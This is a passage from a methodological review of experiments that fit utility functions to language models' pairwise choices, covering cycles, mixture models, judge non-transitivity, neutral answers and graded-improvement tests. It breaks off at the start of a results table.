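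This doesn't show that GPT-4o has such gaps, since a single utility with some noise would fit the same three numbers. But it does show that beating the random baseline doesn't rule out incomplete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences still has many clear ones, and most randomly chosen pairs from this list are easy, because the outcomes include an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, a gift of $10 and a fall in global poverty. Accuracy on pairs with close utilities would be more informative, especially if the researchers also varied the outcomes slightly.

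The difference matters when they use the utilities to calculate exchange rates. For N units of a good, such as lives saved in one country, they fit a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and then look for the amounts of two goods that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o treats about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. The method yields an exact rate whenever the curves fit well, even if the model has no ranking over a wide range of amounts. And because the curve is logarithmic, moderate differences in utility become large ratios. If a is 0.5 for both goods, a difference of 1.15 in b is enough for a tenfold exchange rate. A model with several utilities would have several rates, and the reported one would be a compromise between them.

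### What the robustness checks vary

To find out whether the utilities depend on how they ask, Mazeika and colleagues changed the prompts in five ways and fitted the utilities again:

- They translated the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example by asking which choice the model would select.
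- They replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They put the question after long records of software debugging.

The mean utilities remained highly correlated throughout. They also correlated at more than 0.99 across temperature settings, although GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers per question. The utilities of seven outcomes hardly changed over ten stages of a debugging record.

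These results make it unlikely that the fitted ranking comes from one peculiar prompt. But a high correlation still allows many reversals. If two fitted utility functions have normally distributed values that correlate at 0.95, they order about one pair of options in ten differently. Most of these reversals will involve options with close utilities, where a single utility and a set of utilities are most likely to differ.

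The checks also cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Every version forces a choice between outcomes whose meaning stays fixed, so none tests what happens when the model can decline or when one option is slightly improved. The checks don't hold fixed what the model believes about the world when it judges an outcome. The researchers point out that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to learning that it has been. Such a model could care about the same things as another model but have different beliefs.

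The role the model plays makes a much larger difference. Mazeika and colleagues also asked a model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted separate utilities over 6,000 tasks to a model's default assistant and to six other personas, including a slacker and a mathematician. No two sets correlated at more than 0.51. Each persona may still have complete preferences. But if a model switched personas between answers, its answers would mix different orderings, even though a prompt that held the persona fixed would show a single ranking.

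### Newer models

Later studies confirm that one ranking predicts most choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a mean accuracy of 94.4% on held-out choices across its seven newer models. Buchanan and Foster, whose models include Claude 4.6 Sonnet, report transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1 for economic choices.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, the most capable being GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to start the one it chose, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes were hypothetical. In one experiment the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from Quora. More capable models had cycles less often (the correlation between cycle rate and score on an intelligence index was −0.67). They also had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted choice probabilities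 were further from 50% (a correlation of 0.51).

Some of these cycles may come from position bias rather than cyclic preferences. Wang and colleagues randomised which task came first, so a model that always picks the first option will choose at random, and a quarter of its triads will form cycles. When they excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation for Quora questions weakened to −0.60. For a second set of tasks, taken from real occupations, it was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider a model incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. But the cause matters for deciding between incomplete and intransitive preferences, because a model that names the first option whenever it has no ranking will produce cycles without having a cyclic preference.

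Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge the claim that coherence grows with scale. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. For each alternative, a series of seven passed if no stronger version won less often than a weaker one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of series, or 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small drop in win rate fails a series, but the results show that a good fit on a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to variations on them.

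### Every pair of 144 teaching scenarios

Mazeika and colleagues' method skips most pairs. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used a shorter list and tested every pair. He began with 48 principles for using AI in education, which a panel of experts had helped to write and then rated. For each principle he wrote one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that violated it. GPT-5.1 then compared all 10,296 pairs of the resulting 144 scenarios, in German, five times in each order.

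Only 22 of 10,000 randomly selected triads were cyclic. A Thurstonian model predicted the winner in 9,554 of 10,296 pairs (92.8%). Autenrieth fitted the utilities to the same pairs, so this isn't held-out accuracy and isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92.0%, though overfitting should be slight with so many pairs and only 288 fitted parameters.

The design also makes a single ranking easy to find. In 6,912 of the pairs, about two thirds, the scenarios differ in whether they follow a principle, violate it or do neither. A model that has learned what good teaching looks like could answer most of these without weighing one principle against another. In the highest-ranked scenario, material is adapted automatically for a visually impaired learner, and in the lowest, Western culture is presented as superior. Conflicts between principles matter more in the other 3,384 pairs, such as those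 in which both scenarios follow a principle. If all 742 failures were among these pairs, accuracy on them would be only 78%.

GPT-5.1 chose the same option all ten times in 7,606 pairs and split 5–5 in 1,018. (Autenrieth also gives 82.1% as the share of pairs with a preference other than 50%, but these counts imply 90.1%.) Choosing at random can't explain all the even splits, because it would also have produced about 3,100 uneven splits, such as 6–4 and 7–3, and there were only 1,672. Many of the even splits must therefore come from answers that followed the order of the options, which could reflect indifference or a gap in its preferences.

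Autenrieth's main conclusion is that GPT-5.1 takes coherent positions even where experts disagree. For example, it chose scenarios about emotional matters in 60% of the comparisons that included them, a higher rate than for any other topic, while the experts were divided over whether AI should have a role in emotional matters at all. But GPT-5.1 had to answer "A" or "B", so it could express neutrality only by splitting its answers between the two. The average win rate for a whole topic doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 was neutral on the contested questions, because it doesn't show how many of the 1,018 even splits concern them.

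## Experiments that find cycles and fit several orderings

A single ranking predicts about nine in ten of a language model's choices between outcomes. The rest may be noise around that ranking or may follow other rankings. Chawla and colleagues argue for the second explanation, using answers from seven open-weight models. In two of their four tasks, which call for judgment, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier or which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. In the other two, which have correct answers, they chose which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task has 50 items, and every model compared every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

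### A test against any single ordering

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with equal noise could have produced the answers. They scored each item by its average win rate against the other 49, then fit the curve that best predicted the choice frequencies from the differences in score. The curve could take any shape that never falls as the difference grows, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires a logistic curve.

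They then measured how far the answers fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over all triads, counting it as zero for triads with no violation. Some shortfall will arise by chance even under a single ranking, so they also used the fitted curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and calculated the average shortfall in each. For nearly every combination of model and task, the real answers had a significantly larger shortfall than the simulated ones.

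As an earlier section explained, this counts against equal noise but not against the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used. But in one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. A Thurstonian model with independent noise can't produce a majority cycle like this, whatever its variances. A count of such cycles would therefore be more informative than the average shortfall, which unequal noise can also increase.

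### Effects of position, wording and labels

Some violations might come from the way researchers ask the questions. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The shortfall was still significantly larger than in the simulations. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the choice of pedestrians. (Each task has 19,600 triads, so even a tiny excess can be statistically significant.)

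Showing options in a fixed order doesn't remove position bias. Suppose a model scores a beach holiday at 0, a city holiday at 5 and a mountain holiday at 12, and adds 10 to whichever option comes first. If the options always appear in alphabetical order, the beach beats the city by 10 to 5, the city beats the mountains by 15 to 12, and the mountains beat the beach by 12 to 10. The model has a single utility function, but its choices form a cycle. The cycle disappears if we test each pair in both orders, because the mountains beat the beach both times and the other two pairs split evenly.

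In the fixed-order tests, the item with the lower number in the list always came first or always came second, so position bias could have created violations in the same way. The pooled results rule out a constant position bias, but they combine four wordings, each of which might produce a different ranking. Excluding both explanations would require keeping the wording fixed and averaging over the two orders.

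The labels are another possible cause. According to the published algorithm, the software draws two random letters for each pair and uses them in every question about that pair. If a model tends to pick Q over T, that bias favours the same item every time, so repeating the question doesn't average it out. The resulting choices would look like a violation of any single ordering.

### Fitting up to five rankings

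To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. The probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ]

Each answer comes from component k with probability πₖ. Within that component, the answer is a fair coin toss with probability αₖ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that component's own scores θ. The researchers allow up to five components, with a prior that favours using few of them.

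They summarise the weights by an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two components count as 2 if their weights are equal, but as only 1.4 if the weights are 90% and 10%. The table gives the results, with asterisks on four fits that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

| Model | Pedestrians | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
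| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Eight of the 28 fits need only one component. In the others, the number varies so much that no model is simply "plural" or "single". Gemma 4 31B, for example, needs one component for three tasks but about three for jokes. The highest numbers are the least certain, because in simulations with known components, the method recovered the scores less accurately when there were five. A high number also doesn't show that the components disagree much, because two almost identical rankings with equal weights would count as 2.

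Adding components to the mixture never worsens its best fit to the same data, so the researchers also tested predictions on unseen pairs. They divided the 1,225 pairs in each task into five groups and predicted the choice frequencies in each group from a model fitted to the other four. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without coin tosses. Biased labels can't easily explain an improvement on unseen pairs, because the software draws the letters for each pair independently.

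The gains were largest for pedestrians and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations. Chawla and colleagues say this is because jokes and populations need little more than one component. Their own figures don't support this, since five of the seven models have an effective number of components above 1.6 for jokes, and OLMo has 4.86 for populations. If that many components hardly improve the predictions, they are weak evidence that the model has several rankings.

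Even the larger gains were measured only against models with equal noise. The researchers did not include a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which would need 100 numbers for 50 items, compared with 250 scores for five components. A mixture can also outperform Bradley–Terry when all its components rank the items in the same order. If some components have widely spaced scores and others have closely spaced ones, together they produce a curve that the logistic formula can't match. A fair comparison would therefore include a single-ranking model with unequal noise and another with a more flexible curve.

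### Moral disagreement and factual confusion

The pedestrian task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's judgments about such crashes. Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture to the human data and find three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, is harder to describe.

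Gemma 4 31B has a single component, whose scores correlate at 0.68 with those of the largest human component. Gemma 3 12B has two, and neither resembles a familiar moral view. One favours sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The two models' overall rankings are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

Comparing components can reveal similarities and differences between models that their overall rankings don't show. Some components of Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B disagree even though the two models rank the pedestrians similarly overall, while DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B share some similar components despite dissimilar overall rankings. The human components have an obvious source, since the answers came from many people who may have had different values. It is less clear where a language model's components come from, and the factual tasks show that they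 needn't represent values at all.

DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, has about three components for city populations. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, rank Denver third, nearly level with New York, while the largest component ranks it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Triads that include Denver violate the strong form more than twice as often as average. The components evidently reflect conflicting information about Denver rather than several views about what makes a city populous. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion".

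A single ranking in which Denver has a very noisy score would produce a similar pattern. A very noisy score for a pedestrian or a joke could do the same, so we can't tell from the number of components alone whether a model has several values or is unsure about a few items.

### Violations that the mixture does not explain

Models that need only one component have somewhat fewer violations than the others, but the gap should be much larger if several rankings were the main cause. In the tests with a fixed wording and order, the eight fits with one component have an average excess shortfall of 3.3 percentage points, and the other 19 for which the paper gives a figure average 4.1. Gemma 4 31B needs only one component for pedestrians and has an excess of 3.3 points. OLMo needs only one for half-lives and has an excess of 7.7 points, almost the same as DeepSeek's 7.8 for pedestrians, where DeepSeek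 needs nearly five. Position bias may account for some of the violations in the models that need one component, but it could account for some of those in the other models too.

The components might also reflect the wording of the prompt. Two of the four wordings give the model a role. If a model ranked jokes one way as a comedian and another way without a role, a mixture fitted to all its answers would have two components with equal weights. GPT-OSS has an effective number of components of 2.00 for jokes and 1.99 for half-lives, which is what such a split would produce, though other combinations of weights could give the same numbers. The tests with fixed wording show that wording doesn't cause all the violations. But Chawla and colleagues fit the mixture only to the pooled answers, so their results don't show whether the components remain when the wording is fixed. Fitting the mixture separately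 to each wording would show whether they do.

The rankings in a mixture are also hard to identify. If half of a model's answers come from the ranking mountains, city, beach and half from the reverse, every pair splits evenly. Any other ranking combined with its reverse gives the same result, so the choice frequencies can't show which rankings produced them. In the fitted models, assumptions about the scores and the noise help select one set of components. Chawla and colleagues note that no evidence outside the fit yet confirms these components, and suggest looking for them in models' written reasoning or internal activations. Without such evidence, descriptions such as "protects the vulnerable" apply to components of a statistical summary that might have been divided differently.

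*Do large language models rank moral values?* tests more directly whether any mixture of rankings could produce a model's choices. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of wrongdoings that violated different moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, and asked which was worse. The seven principles formed 21 pairs, and each model judged them at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 12 sets of 21 pairs per model. Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a single ranking in the weak sense that the model followed it at least half the time on every pair. Only 13 fit any mixture of rankings.

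A set can fit a single ranking in this weak sense without fitting any mixture, as in the example of the adviser who chose A over C only 70% of the time. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models instead of estimating them from repeated answers, so even a slight violation could make a set fail.

When they averaged the probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets, so it was a product of the averaging. Chawla and colleagues pooled answers over eight conditions, so a mixture that fits their pooled data may not fit the answers in any one condition.

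These failures aren't clear evidence of cyclic preferences either. Each set kept the same order throughout, so position bias could have produced cycles, as it did in the holiday example. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Averaging the two orders within each level of severity would show how many failures remain without this bias.

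### A mixture is not an incomplete preference

Even if a mixture of orderings fits perfectly, it doesn't show that a model's preferences are incomplete, because each component has a score for every item and is therefore a complete ranking.

We can infer preferential gaps from a mixture only if we assume something about how the model chooses. Suppose it prefers one option to another only when all its utilities agree, and settles a forced choice by drawing one utility at random when they disagree. The mixture's components would then be the utilities in a multi-utility representation, and the pairs on which they disagree would be gaps. Chawla and colleagues' data do not test this assumption. A model with no gaps could give the same answers if its complete ranking changed from one answer to the next.

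The assumption also has odd consequences. The weights in a mixture affect how often each option wins, but a multi-utility representation has no weights, so a component that produced 1% of the answers could create as many gaps as one that produced 59%. The assumption would also treat conflicting information about Denver as a lack of preference, although the question was which city had more people. The assumption is more plausible where the components represent values that the model takes into account every time, but forced choices don't show whether they do.

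### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers often ask one language model to compare the answers of others, to rank those models or to provide training data. Cycles in its judgments make the rankings depend on which answers it compares. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied this with GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. For each instruction, the judge compared the answers of three models in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged its preference probabilities across the two orders.

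With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced an intransitive result when the three models differed widely in ability, and 8.5% when they were close. These figures include intransitive ties. The researchers count any average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so a judge that prefers A to B but ties both with C is intransitive by their definition. Without this rule, there are almost no ties, and the figures fall to 0.25% and 2.9%. Strict cycles are therefore rare, but they are more common when the answers are closer in quality. A single noisy utility would produce the same trend, because noise can more easily reverse a close comparison.

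The definition matters even more for GPT-3.5-Turbo. More than 20% of its results were intransitive when the researchers counted ties, whether or not the models were close in ability, but at most 2% were strict cycles. It often picked an answer because of where the answer appeared, so averaging the two orders gave many results near 50%.

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the three models of similar ability contained 23 strict cycles. Position bias accompanied 22 of them, with at least one verdict changing when the answers swapped places. The remaining cycle was the only one among the 217 instructions for which all three verdicts were stable. Xu and colleagues take that cycle, and similar cases in their other comparisons, as evidence that position bias isn't the only cause. Close answers may produce both cycles and unstable verdicts, so the counts don't prove that position bias caused the other 22.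 But they provide little evidence of a stable cyclic preference.

Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its verdicts more stable, but it also raised the number of strict cycles from 23 to 47. When the researchers averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked, meaning no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. As with the moral principles, an average can be transitive even when many of the individual judgments are not.

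Pokharel and colleagues also counted cycles when their three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared people who needed housing help or emergency care, in four groups of 325 to 698 people. About 2% to 5% of triads were cyclic, depending on the model and the group, compared with 25% if the choices were random. Each comparison presented the two people in random order, so position bias may have contributed to these cycles too.

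The rate of cyclic triads stayed about the same as Pokharel and colleagues included more people. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores, it would fall towards zero, because each new person widens the range of scores and makes most triads easier. They conclude that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, in which close comparisons are the hardest. But they picked their smaller groups at random from the full group, and a random subset has, on average, the same rate of cyclic triads as the full group, whatever process produced the answers. The constant rate is therefore no evidence against Bradley–Terry or for any other model.

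### Whether newer judges cycle less

A newer judge can produce more cycles than an older one on the same task. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where judges compared long answers to questions, 4.7% of GPT-4o's tested triads were cyclic, compared with 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, which are both newer. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four older judges, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, compared summaries and had rates between 0.8% and 4.1%, with most of the cycles in a few documents. The tasks in the two studies differ too much for their rates to show a trend.

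Stronger judges tend to be less sensitive to the order of the answers. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. In one version the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the other they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the verdict on a pair changed with the order.

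| Judge | Answers of varied quality | Answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |

Feng and colleagues also calculated the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 verdicts on a question to fit one ranking, allowing ties. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on similar answers, the average was 4.08. An average of 3.75 pairs per question got contradictory verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and each of these pairs requires at least one change. Cycles and other conflicts between pairs therefore added only about 0.3 changes per question, and less than 0.2 for GPT-5-Chat. These newer judges still often contradict themselves on close answers, but rarely through a stable cycle.

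Some of the contradictions may arise because a judge, like the car buyer described earlier, uses different criteria for different pairs. When a judge first wrote down its criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair, order-dependent verdicts fell by 16%, though most remained.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different measure and reports much higher non-transitivity, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. The measure is the share of answers that belong to a group connected by a loop of verdicts, where a verdict that changes with the order of the two answers counts as a link in both directions. Suppose a judge ranks ten answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and the worst depends on which comes first. The link from the worst back to the best then connects all ten answers in a loop, so the measure gives 100% even though the judge has no strict cycle.

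## Experiments that let the model decline or slightly improve one option

A forced choice always produces a pick, so some experimenters add another answer, such as "no preference". Others gradually improve one option and check whether the model chooses it more often.

### Answers beyond A and B

*Mind the Gap* asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and creativity, two at a time. The models had to suppose that the two values conflict and choose one of four answers: give the first priority, give the second priority, treat them as equal, or "It depends / I cannot decide". The paper used five wordings for every pair. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, meaning "equal" or "depends". Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" about 70% of the time.

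These questions invite neutral answers because they don't describe a situation. Someone with complete preferences over outcomes might put privacy first when a landlord wants to install a camera and security first at an airport, and so answer "it depends" to the general question. The researchers also used 3,000 dilemmas that each describe a situation, such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and two possible actions. Mistral's 8B models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose an action. Neutral answers to concrete dilemmas are better evidence of incomplete preferences, though "depends" may still mean that the description leaves out a relevant fact.

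The neutral option also made the remaining answers more informative. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, its ranking of the values in the abstract correlated at only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When it could answer the abstract questions neutrally, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Many of its forced picks between values were probably arbitrary, since they predicted its choices in the dilemmas so poorly. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices remained to compare.

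One of the best-known results from forced choices is Mazeika and colleagues' calculation that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. This result disappeared when the model could give a neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries and in both orders. GPT-4o chose the middle of a five-point scale, labelled "No preference", for every pair. It again favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no middle.

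Khan and colleagues conclude that the question's format largely creates the apparent preference. GPT-4o doesn't seem to choose the middle of a scale by default. In another of their experiments, GPT-4o and four other models compared cover letters on a similar five-point scale, and the ratings varied widely. But GPT-4o's neutral answers about lives don't establish that it values them equally. It may have no ranking of them, or it may answer neutrally because it has learned that ranking lives by nationality is unacceptable. Slightly improving one option would help to separate these explanations. If GPT-4o values one life in each country exactly equally, and more lives saved are better, it should prefer saving two people in either country to saving one in the other. The experiment didn't test this, because it always compared one person with one person.

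Models don't always take the chance to decline. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as age, drinking and number of dependents. When the possible answers included tossing a coin, the models rarely chose it, although people often express indecision in such cases. Without the coin, 17.3% of people's answers went to the less popular patient, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from the models, depending on the model. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the human answers came from many people, who may each have been quite sure but disagreed with one another.

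A model may treat a coin toss as an irresponsible way to allocate a kidney but "no preference" between nationalities as fair, so the two neutral answers needn't measure the same thing. After further training on a small number of human decisions, the models in the kidney study expressed indecision more often, though still not in the same cases as people. A model could learn to decline more often without changing how it ranks the patients.

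### A completeness test that allows only indifference

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) explicitly test completeness in *Sparks of Rationality*. They ask a model to choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then ask again with the options in reverse order. The model may answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". It passes if it makes the same choice both times, and fails if its choice changes with the order or if it answers that the options are "undecidable" or "incomparable". Models that reason before answering do better on the paper's rationality tests than models that answer at once.

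The sample question gives a model no permitted way to say that it cannot rank the options. Writing "incomparable" is not allowed, but a model can pass by using a fixed rule to pick one option. Reasoning models may well have such a rule, since Tak and colleagues find that they tend to maximise expected money without being told to. Their higher scores could therefore come from choosing more consistently, whether or not their preferences are complete.

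An answer of "Indifferent" can also mean that the model couldn't decide. In one published example, Qwen3 8B compared $105 tomorrow with $100 today, wrote that it couldn't tell which was better without an interest rate, and answered "Indifferent". An agent that was indifferent between the two would prefer $106 tomorrow to $100 today, but the model's reason for not choosing would still apply, because the interest rate would still be missing. Given a choice between $20 and $30, the same model wrote that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI has no preferences and can't receive money.

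### Why a model might decline

Besides indifference or a gap, a neutral answer may reflect trained caution or a failure to work out a ranking that exists.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested how well four models handle gaps in preference information when the correct answer is known. They described someone else's preferences to the models and asked what follows. One task lists up to 150 statements of the form "a is preferred to b" about 100 items. If a chain of statements links the two items in the question, transitivity gives the answer; otherwise, nothing follows. The table shows how often each model was right with 150 statements when it could answer freely and when it chose from a list that included "not enough information".

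| Model | Nothing follows: free answer | Nothing follows: list | An answer follows: free answer | An answer follows: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The extra option helped Gemini with no downside. Claude went from never recognising a gap to often reporting one where an answer did follow. GPT-5.2's results in the first two columns look excellent mainly because it gave up easily. As the table shows, it always found the answer for chains of length three, but only 17% of the time for chains of length nine. A model's answer that it can't decide may therefore reflect a failed search for a ranking that does exist.

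The models made the opposite mistake when they compared bundles. Suppose a woman likes sushi most, then burgers, then jambalaya, then tiramisu. We can't infer from this ranking whether she would rather have sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya. The four models recognised this in at most 20% of such cases, and usually in none. They almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write programs to solve the problem, the models built similar assumptions into them.

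These are gaps in the information a model has about another person, so the results don't show how models handle gaps in their own preferences. But they do show that a model can fill a gap with a fixed rule without indicating that it has. If a model handled its own unranked options this way, it would choose consistently and not give neutral answers. How often a model gives neutral answers is therefore only weak evidence of whether its preferences are complete.

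Improving one option in steps would help to separate indifference from a gap in the model's preferences, and could also help to identify the other reasons for declining. A model trained never to rank lives by nationality might still decline when the choice is between one person in one country and a thousand in another. If a model declines because its search has failed, a shorter or clearer description should help more than a better option. None of these studies made that comparison.

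### The car and the letter A

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a choice that changes with the order of the options. Tak and colleagues count it as a failure of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as indifference, which is compatible with completeness. In the earlier example, GPT-4o always answers "A" when offered a car and $3,000 in either order, but it prefers the car to $1,000 and prefers $10,000 to the car.

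If GPT-4o really is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, then by the logic of the small-improvement test it must prefer $3,020 to the car and the car to $2,980. It can be indifferent at only one price. At $3,020, it should therefore choose the money in both orders instead of answering "A" each time.

It would be a coincidence for a round number to be that one price, unless the researchers searched for it or GPT-4o treats the car as worth exactly $3,000. The always-"A" pattern more likely covers a range of prices. A preferential gap would produce such a range if the model answered "A" whenever it had no ranking, but so would a complete ranking combined with a strong bias towards the first option.

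To see how, let b be the bias towards the first option and u the model's utility function, and suppose that

log-odds of "A" = b + u(first option) − u(second option).

Let b be 4, let each extra $1,000 add 4 to utility, and let the car be worth the same as $3,200. The car is then worth $200 more than $3,000, a utility difference of 0.8. With $3,000 listed first, the log-odds of "A" are 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, so the model answers "A" 96% of the time. With the car first, they are 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, and it answers "A" 99% of the time. It still clearly prefers the car to $1,000 and $10,000 to the car, as GPT-4o does. For amounts between $2,200 and $4,200, "A" is the likelier answer in both orders, so an extra $20 makes almost no difference to its answers.

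All three explanations fit the three published prices. The table shows two further comparisons that would help distinguish them. In the first two rows, the model answers "A" whenever it prefers neither option.

| Explanation | $3,000 or the car | $3,020 or the car | $3,020 or $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact indifference | "A" in both orders | The money in both orders | $3,020 in both orders |
| Preferential gap | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | $3,020 in both orders |
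| Complete ranking, strong position bias | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders | "A" in both orders |

A constant position bias works like the threshold in a semiorder, because the model makes the same choice in both orders only when the difference in utility exceeds the bias. A second small improvement therefore makes the test stronger. If a model prefers $3,040 to $3,020 and $3,020 to $3,000, whichever comes first, a constant bias can't make it answer "A" in both orders when it compares each of the three sums with the car. Position bias could still explain such a result if it is weaker for easy comparisons, such as those between two sums of money.

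With an open-weight model, researchers could read the log-odds directly. Subtracting the log-odds for one order from those for the other cancels the bias and leaves twice the difference in utility. In the example, 3.2 − 4.8 = −1.6, so the money is worth 0.8 less than the car. At $3,020 the difference would shrink to 0.72. Researchers could then see whether the extra $20 affects the comparison with the car, even if the model's answer never changes.

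### One hundred ladders of graded outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues ran the largest test of graded improvements. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. They excluded the 17 outcomes that were simply sums of money because they wanted the versions to differ in quality, not just in amount. Their results therefore can't be used to answer the question about the car, but the outcomes cover subjects from personal finance to global politics.

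For each outcome, Claude Opus 4.6 identified one property that made it more or less desirable and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions, forming a ladder of seven with the original. The researchers revised some versions by hand and had GPT-5.5 check 146 ladders. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 chose the better of two versions at least 95% of the time and could put all seven in the right order after a shuffle. They also dropped ladders in which most steps clearly changed something besides the chosen property, which left 100 ladders.

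Each model then compared every version with 30 fixed statements from other subjects. It answered each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order, for a total of about 420,000 answers per model. The seven win rates for each ladder and fixed statement form a curve, giving 3,000 curves per model. In a separate test, the models compared the versions within each ladder with one another.

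In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model answering at once, and the second is for the same model reasoning first. A dash means the researchers did not run the model that way. A curve "never falls" if a better version of the option never wins less often than a worse one, which the researchers call strict monotonicity. A curve "rises" if it has a statistically significant upward trend.

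| Model | Curve never falls (%) | Curve rises (%) | Better version chosen within ladder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
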